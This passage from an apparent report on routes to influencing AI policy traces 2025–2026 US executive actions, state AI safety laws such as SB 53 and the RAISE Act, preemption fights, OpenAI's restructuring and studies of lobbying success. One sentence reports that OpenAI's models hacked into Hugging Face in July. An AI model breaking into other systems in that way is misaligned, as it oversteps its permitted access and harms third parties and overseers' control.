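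The draft resembled an earlier proposal. Ball, by then outside government again, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, had argued in the online publication *Lawfare* for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier points out the likeness himself in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), written with Rozenshtein. He has an obvious interest in noticing it, and the drafters may have borrowed nothing from the proposal, because CAISI's existing agreements with the companies offered an equally good template.

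The White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks had called Trump that morning without anyone else knowing, according to an official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

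This episode is evidence against the view that only people in office can act at the decisive moment. Sacks no longer ran AI policy. He and Zuckerberg sat on the president's council of science advisers, which can only give advice, and Musk held no government post. Yet the three stopped a text that several agencies had agreed on.

Semafor attributes their success to sympathetic officials inside government, at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. They also had access that few outsiders have. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory, without success. OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured the order, but the ceremony still did not go ahead.

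The drafters still got most of what they wanted. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he had called off the first. The text was almost identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The one notable change, according to CSIS, was that the period of early government access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. The callers had therefore shortened early access by up to 60 days per model, in a scheme that was voluntary for companies.

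### Eighteen days of export controls

Trump included a clause in the June order stating that it did not authorise compulsory licences for releasing AI models. Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. He signed a letter telling the company that it needed an export licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department can use this kind of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, to apply export rules to a named company without first writing a general regulation.

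Anthropic responded to a government export controls directive by disabling two new frontier models days after launching them, because it could not easily sort its users by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). No think tank could have researched and published anything useful in that time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* shows that lawyers outside government had to rely on Anthropic's description of the letter because the government did not release it.

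Most officials had no part in the decision either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and were not legally required to. An AI specialist at the State Department or the Pentagon, even one with the right clearance and years of experience, could have first heard about the decision on the news.

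The CAISI researchers who tested Anthropic's strengthened safeguards did have a part in the lifting of the licence requirement. Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). How much weight he gave the tests is not public. Even so, this is probably the best case from these years of technical staff affecting a major decision within weeks, and they could do it only because CAISI had already hired them.

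### The testing framework that outsiders could not read

Trump left the hardest questions in the June order to officials. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for examining "covered frontier models", the order's term for the AI models most capable of cyberattacks. The NSA's director would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not distinguish between closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open ones, which anyone can download.

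The officials who wrote the framework themselves decided to cover only closed models, and they added that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They also did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". This strongly supports the argument from implementation. Someone who read the order in June could not have known that it would exempt a whole class of models, and anyone who wanted to object had to reach the drafters in June or July.

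On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, as Constantin points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August officials met staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Attendees could look at the final text but not scan or photograph it, so they have since had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

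Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the NSC under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy around the White House's AI model evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). He still knew how such rules work after leaving government, but he could not comment usefully on a document he had not seen.

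Secrecy may also have made the framework worse. In July, while officials were finishing it, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The final version contained no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, and the omission became public only in September. If the White House had published a draft for comment, as agencies often do with regulations, somebody would very likely have pointed it out.

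*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked for the framework's text. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

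Working in government did not guarantee access to the framework, though. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies had marked up a draft before the August meeting, while policymakers and allied governments outside the process had to guess at its contents. A Senate staffer writing a bill on model testing may well have known less about the government's scheme than a policy manager at OpenAI. Smaller companies also lacked information, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports worries that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

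### The September accord and the White House task force

On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Only a president could have made every agency change its vocabulary. But officials can use formal power on things that hardly matter, and it is difficult to see what risk this order reduces.

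The same day, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which had more substance but no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised strong internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. The Straits Times also reports, in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

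It is not clear who wrote the accord or how long they took. Researchers outside government had been calling for independent audits of AI companies for years, and the companies had to accept every clause, so outsiders probably shaped it at least as much as White House staff did. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the accord as an alternative to regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

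Five days later Trump named the leaders of a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. They were Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Clayton and Ferguson would head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Congress has given the group no powers, so it has to act through its members' agencies (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It formally adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Part of its task, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, is to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the cabinet.

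These four have extensive access to power, but their backgrounds are in law, business and venture capital. The day after the announcement, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported doubts about the group's expertise. CISA was not part of the task force, although it had shared responsibility for the testing framework in June and has long experience of working with the companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals. It was still missing a month later, when experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with those companies without it (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

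The three senior officials who are planned to move from CAISI to the White House know how to test models, but their move would not replace CISA's contacts. Outsiders who have worked with hospitals or utilities on security could therefore help the task force, if its members ask them.

### Borrowed proposals, excluded officials and short-lived orders

Sceptics of joining government reply that officials under pressure use proposals others have already written. These cases largely support this. Khan's paper came before the chip controls, RAND reportedly contributed to Biden's order, and companies edited the testing framework. The June order is a less certain example, because its drafters could have worked from CAISI's agreements alone.

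But hardly any of the known contributors were newcomers. Matheny and Ball had recently left the White House, Khan was about to enter government, and the companies owned the models that officials wanted to test. The 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan came from a much wider group, but it is hard to trace what any of them changed. These cases offer little evidence that a young researcher can influence an executive order just by publishing a good paper.

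Sceptics also say that many people in government have no say in important decisions, and the events of 2026 strongly support them. Trump shelved a draft that several agencies had spent weeks negotiating. Lutnick imposed export controls without an interagency review, and CISA, a joint author of the framework in June, was absent in October. CAISI's testers appear to have been an exception. Someone who takes a government job mainly to be present in an emergency should ask whether the office was consulted in the last emergency.

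The last reply is that a president can undo executive action as easily as take it. The table shows how long each decision took and what became of it.

| Decision | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | 20 months from Biden's inauguration | Survived a change of president; loosened from December 2025 |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | 11 months from ChatGPT's release | Revoked after less than 15 months |
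| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 6 months from Trump's instruction | White House still citing it in June 2026 |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | About 2 months from the Mythos announcement | Led to the testing framework |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Days from the models' launch | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | About 60 days | Voluntary, and unpublished in September |
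| Accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Unclear | No legal force |

Only the first two have faced a change of president, and only the chip controls survived it. They had support in both parties and rested on a law Congress passed in 2018, whereas Biden's order was closely associated with him and his party. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that officials' work may last longer when it has bipartisan support and a basis in law. The chip controls also took the longest of the seven to prepare.

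Executive decisions on AI have more often changed too quickly for companies or officials to plan around them than proved hard to correct. 80,000 Hours warns that mistakes in government tend to persist because government moves slowly and resists change. That may well be true of statutes, and the A800 loophole did stay open for a year.

How much it matters that a president's order can be reversed depends on when one expects transformative AI. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so someone who expects it in 2027 or 2028 has little reason to worry that a successor will revoke the order. The greater risk is that Trump himself changes his mind within days, as he did in May 2026. If someone expects transformative AI in 2031, an order signed now has to survive the next inauguration, and Biden's was revoked within a day of the last one.

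## Which AI laws and decisions have outside groups changed, and how long did it take?

A statute takes longer to make than an executive order, but a new president cannot revoke it on the first day in office. Outside groups also have more opportunity to influence statutes. Few state legislators have staff who know much about AI, and an advocacy group can offer them a draft, witnesses and supporters without waiting for anyone to hire it. Since 2023 such groups have helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, stop Congress from overriding state laws, and win conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. Their quickest success, blocking a proposal, took seven weeks. New laws took between nine months and three years, and those in California and New York lost important provisions in the process.

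### California's first bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, outlined an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that asks a legislator to carry a bill and usually helps write and promote it. These groups were therefore involved from the start, although only legislators could amend the bill or vote on it.

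SB 1047 would have required developers to safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train, as Brice (2024) reports in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists SB 1047's other requirements for these models, which included a way to shut a model down completely, annual audits by independent assessors, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

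California legislators softened SB 1047 before passing it, replacing a proposed new enforcement department with a board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The change did little to reduce industry opposition. OpenAI opposed the bill, Gluck (2024) notes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, and the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, counts 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition.

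Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, less than eight months after Wiener introduced it. The Hill reports that he argued a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The sponsors had won majorities in both chambers, but their opponents needed to persuade only the governor. The sponsors claimed in a joint statement that day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), that the bill had put AI safety at the forefront of a national movement, and they promised to keep working on legislation.

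### The governor's panel and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts to write a framework for regulating the most advanced models. The group, whose leaders included Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published a draft in March 2025 and a final report that June. Its members were outsiders too, but Newsom had chosen them, which gave them a standing with him that the sponsors of SB 1047 lacked. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risk and an independent party checks.

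Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the panel reported, he added a requirement that large developers publish and follow safety plans. The bill also required independent audits from 2030. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* links the audits to the panel's "trust but verify" idea. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53.

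Bargaining over SB 53 then began. The Assembly's appropriations committee passed a weaker version on 29 August, and legislators published dozens of further changes on 5 September, a week before the vote. The table compares the three versions.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10–30% of a model's computing cost | $10 million | $1 million |
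| Developers with the fullest duties | Those whose models cost over $100 million to train | Annual revenue over $100 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Stolen or altered model weights | Must report | Must report | Must report only if someone is hurt or killed |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and a thief who copies them can remove the system's safeguards. SB 53 now doesn't require a company that discovers such a theft to tell the state until somebody is hurt. This seems a bad compromise, since a report is most useful before the harm. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, told the Public Press that such a theft "should be a huge, huge red flag".

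It is hard to find out who asked for each change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains the cuts only as a response to "opposition concerns". Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade association. But Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his office would not say who had edited individual lines. A second Public Press article attributes the narrower whistleblower clause to bargaining with industry in the final weeks.

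At least one change made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as an event that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Wiener in a hearing where that number had come from, and the final law uses 50, apparently because of her question. No outside group seems to have campaigned for this change.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. That was almost 20 months after Wiener introduced that earlier bill and two years after his first outline. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's emergency office must publish its first summary of reported incidents by January 2027.

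Advocates got a binding California law, SB 53, that makes the largest developers disclose their safety plans and tell the truth about them, but it doesn't require an independent check on those plans. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the provisions on safety, accountability and governance as "vague", and observes that the law reflects what the state's politics would accept. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project defends it as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that the disclosures will help legislators write better rules later. A law whose main benefit is to inform later ones is less useful to someone who expects transformative AI in 2027, because those later laws may come too late.

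### New York's RAISE Act

New York took nine months to enact its AI safety law. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed it that June. The version the legislature passed required companies to report any incident that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also let state officials read most of what companies redacted from their safety plans, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better.

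Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing most of the act's text with that of California's law. She signed the act in December 2025, only after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the largest fine to $3 million. Bores and Gounardes kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after its introduction.

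New York's nine months are somewhat misleading, because its legislators could learn from SB 1047 and Hochul could copy SB 53. In both states, advocates won large majorities in the legislature and then lost ground with the governor, whose staff work largely out of public view. A trusted adviser to Newsom or Hochul could probably have saved more of either bill in its last month than another campaigner. This is good evidence for the inside route, but only for someone already in that post.

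### The federal attempt to override state laws

These laws would have mattered little if Congress had used *preemption*, federal law or action that overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May.

The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general, about 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium. AI safety groups, unions, child-safety campaigners and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon all lobbied against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed on a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July, seven weeks after the moratorium was introduced, the Senate voted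 99 to 1 to remove it.

That vote makes the victory look easier than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so opponents needed four Republican votes even with every Democrat on their side, and most of the other Republicans changed sides only after the compromise collapsed. Advocates found the allies and kept the issue in the news, but the governors and attorneys general held office, and Blackburn could offer the amendment because she was a senator. AI safety groups helped build the coalition, but its most persuasive members had their own reasons to protect state power.

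Supporters of preemption soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders were circulating new language by November 2025. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of the broadband funding of states with "onerous" AI laws.

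The order could not repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, contested every step that followed, none of which was a statute. These steps included a White House plan for legislation in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July, under which laws like Colorado's could be invalid if they conflicted with federal rules.

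Federal pressure may have helped undo the broad AI law that Colorado passed in 2024. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because Polis had been asking for changes since the day he signed the original. Groups that had counted the 2024 law as a win kept little of what they had gained two years later.

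Proposals in Congress have steadily become less restrictive of the states. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would be audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

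Seven weeks later the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on that draft (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in only three areas, which are also the main subjects of the Californian and New York laws: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill requires independent audits (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*), a provision that California had dropped ten months earlier, in September 2025.

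Senate negotiators took a different approach. In September they wanted to let Washington block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, talks between Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz was complaining that no committee could act before the election.

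On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. In June she had backed a three-year freeze. Pressure from outside groups may have changed her position, but so may the prospect of a majority that no longer needs Republican votes in the House. In about 18 months, supporters of preemption have gone from proposing a ten-year ban to arguing about how to protect the stricter states. None of their bills has become law.

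### Conditions on OpenAI

Advocates can sometimes get a binding result without a new law. OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. In January 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. That December the company announced a plan for its nonprofit parent to give up control of the business. A coalition of California charities objected, and in April 2025 former employees, lawyers and AI researchers published a letter asking Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan.

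OpenAI reversed itself in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. On 28 October both officials let an amended restructuring go ahead on conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, a safety committee under the nonprofit can halt a model's release, and directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security questions.

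The agreement came almost 22 months after Public Citizen's letter and ten months after OpenAI's announcement. The outsiders supplied legal arguments and made it embarrassing to approve the deal quietly. Jennings and Bonta had the power to block the deal, and their lawyers negotiated the terms. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, so OpenAI had several reasons to compromise. Many critics were disappointed because they had wanted a more independent nonprofit with a larger share of the company's value. But the conditions took effect at once, and advocates had to convince two offices rather than a legislature.

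### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Union's case is the slowest. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not mention models that can do many different things. In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute asked for rules on these general-purpose systems. National governments first added the term to their working text that November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

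It is hard to know how much the institute's early work mattered, because members of the European Parliament would almost certainly have noticed the gap themselves after ChatGPT. They wrote their own duties for these models in 2023. In November of that year, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with codes of conduct. Start-ups such as France's Mistral lobbied for the change, while researchers and civil society groups campaigned against it. The deal reached in December kept binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The act became law in August 2024, and the duties applied from August 2025, four years after the institute's first paper.

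Outsiders could influence the rules more quickly after the law had passed. The act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote in about ten months, between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The experts held no permanent government posts, and most of the largest AI companies signed the code. Someone who joined this work late could still have affected what companies must do.

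### What campaign money bought in November 2026

Groups on each side also tried to influence who was elected. They used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics. Groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million of that. On the industry's side, Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million, and received money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president.

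Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage counts, including a Senate seat in South Carolina. The Democrats backed by Public First, a network that received $40 million from Anthropic, won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two populist groups that attack AI companies' political money, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's fight against regulation.

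Most of this probably had little to do with the money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the wave. Public First's record also suggests this, since its network used the same message for both parties but won with Democrats and lost with Republicans. Voters were also angry about data centres, and they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats in key races. AI safety groups did not create the anger, which in many places was about electricity bills and land.

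Win rates are a poor guide to influence because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, reached a 92% success rate by winning all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were contested. AI groups can also raise their win rates this way. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who will represent San Francisco in Congress from January 2027, but a Democrat was always going to hold that seat. His election still matters because the sponsors of SB 53 will have a member of the House who has already worked with them on two bills.

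Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI for the Democratic victories. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The exit poll probably overstates the effect, since people can call many issues major and still vote as they always have.

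No law has resulted from the election yet. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait until 2028. Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto. Even if Hashim is right, a donor who started in late 2025 will have waited about 18 months for a result that the Democratic wave might have produced anyway.

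### How long the campaigns took

| Case | First campaign or bill | Binding result | Time to result | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 (as SB 1047) | September 2025 | Almost 20 months | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | January 2027 |
| Defeat of the federal moratorium | May 2025 | July 2025 | 7 weeks | At once |
| Conditions on OpenAI | January 2024 | October 2025 | Almost 22 months | At once |
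| EU general-purpose model rules | August 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years | August 2025 |
| Super PACs in the midterms | Late 2025 | None yet | Over a year so far | – |

Both sides blocked measures much faster than they passed them. Opponents of the moratorium defeated it in seven weeks, and opponents of SB 1047 needed only a veto. To become law, a bill has to get through committees, two chambers and an executive, any of which can stop it.

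However, people can join a campaign after it has started. Someone Encode hired in January 2025 would have seen SB 53 become law nine months later, sooner than some applicants get a federal security clearance. That is an advantage on a two-year timeline, but it depends on choosing a campaign that will soon succeed. In January 2025, four months after the veto, few people could have been sure that this one would.

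Newcomers sometimes get this far. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and it had no former officials to draw on. But Encode took four years to reach SB 1047 and five to reach a signed law on advanced AI.

### Who deserves the credit?

Many groups can claim some credit for SB 53. It had three sponsors and a large coalition of unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations, and Anthropic endorsed it. Wiener's press release on its passage, on the California State Senate website, quotes a Berkeley researcher and the head of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as an achievement for the state. Newsom had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier.

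These accounts can all be true, because a bill may need every one of its supporters to pass. But someone choosing a job needs to know how much one more person would have added, which can't be learned from a list of supporters. A better clue is a provision that one group proposed first and that became law. The EU's rules on general-purpose models come close, although the release of ChatGPT makes it hard to isolate the effect of outside groups. In California, the most distinctive proposal was the audit requirement, which the sponsors had wanted since SB 1047, but it did not become law.

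Failures are even harder to count. SB 53 was one of about 260 bills before the Assembly's appropriations committee in the summer of 2025. The committee decides in private which bills go forward and can kill a bill without a public vote. Hardly anyone writes about the bills it kills or the months advocates spent on them. SB 1047 is a well-known failure only because it came so close to becoming law. These cases therefore cannot give a success rate for AI campaigns, and the true rate is surely lower than the list suggests.

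### What an opponent would conclude

An executive who had funded Leading the Future could conclude from the same record that safety groups mostly win what the industry is willing to concede. Companies objected to audits, large fines and broad reporting duties, and California dropped or scaled back all three. SB 53 fully covers only five companies, according to the Public Press, and the Berkeley researcher quoted in Wiener's press release praised it for building on the companies' voluntary commitments. On this reading, advocates took credit when Republican governors defeated the moratorium and a wave election defeated the industry's candidates.

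This is largely right about the details of the laws but less convincing about the trend. In 2024 the industry argued that California should not regulate advanced models in this way at all. By the end of 2025 two states had done so, and in 2026 a Republican congressman proposed compulsory audits. The companies are unlikely to have moved so far without sustained pressure, though it is impossible to say whose.

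An opponent could also fairly ask whether these groups are outsiders at all, or whether one AI company is using them to write rules that suit it. Anthropic helped with the text of SB 53, endorsed it, and then gave $40 million to the largest campaign network on the safety side. The objection is strongest for the midterms, where Anthropic's gift equalled more than half of everything AI super PACs spent. It is much weaker for SB 1047, which Anthropic criticised and never fully endorsed, and it does not explain why 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium.

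## How often does outside influence work, according to studies of lobbying and policy research?

Researchers cannot calculate a success rate from the known AI campaigns, but they have come closer to one on other subjects. Some tracked what happened on a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. Others randomly chose which officials would hear from a lobbyist or receive a briefing. In these studies, most attempts to change policy failed for years, money helped less than people tend to assume, and support from inside government helped considerably more.

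### How often policy changes at all

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 US federal issues for about four years. Their main difficulty was finding failures, because most issues that lobbyists raise in Washington fail for lack of attention and nobody keeps a list of them. They selected organisations from the lobbying reports required by law, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes.

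After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still had not changed on 58, but it had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

Policy changed on about 31% of issues within two years, which is the figure that matters most for someone with a short timeline. Waiting longer helped only a little, since policy changed on ten of the remaining 68 issues in the next two years. The 31% figure is probably too high for a campaign that starts from nothing, because on about two-thirds of the issues somebody had been lobbying for at least two years before the study began, and on 62 of them the lobbying went on for six years or more.

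These odds apply to people who want to change a policy. Those who defended an existing policy usually kept it, which is consistent with how quickly opponents defeated the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

The changes that did occur also tended to be large. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90% after a report showed that this would reduce car emissions much more than the alternatives. Environmentalists and car makers both supported the rule, and oil refiners struggled to dispute the science. One good report can evidently have a large effect, at least when it reaches an agency that can act on it.

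The sample covers one country around the turn of the century. It probably misses many lawsuits and minor regulations, because lobbyists who deal with Congress rarely handle them. Because it is a sample of issues, it also cannot show how much one additional lobbyist would have achieved.

### Money, presidents and other allies

Baumgartner and colleagues added up the staff, budgets, campaign donations and other resources of the organisations on each side. No correlation between an organisation's resources and its success reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they compared rival sides on the same issue, the side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance.

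One reason is that powerful groups attract powerful opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources, and money looked more useful on those. Much richer challengers won a change on five of 12 issues, and much richer defenders prevented change on six of seven.

The researchers also used a statistical model that accounted for other influences. It estimated that a side seeking change had a 17% chance of getting some within two years if its resources relative to its opponents' were at the 20th percentile, and a 32% chance if they were at the 80th. They found no significant relationship between resources and getting change after four years. Money may therefore bring change somewhat sooner, which makes it more useful on a short timeline than the study's main finding implies.

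The president's position mattered more. When the administration defended the existing policy, the estimated chance of a change within two years was 6%, compared with 24% when it did not. When the administration wanted a change, the defenders' chance of keeping the policy fell from 88% to 29%. Opposition from members of Congress had no comparable effect.

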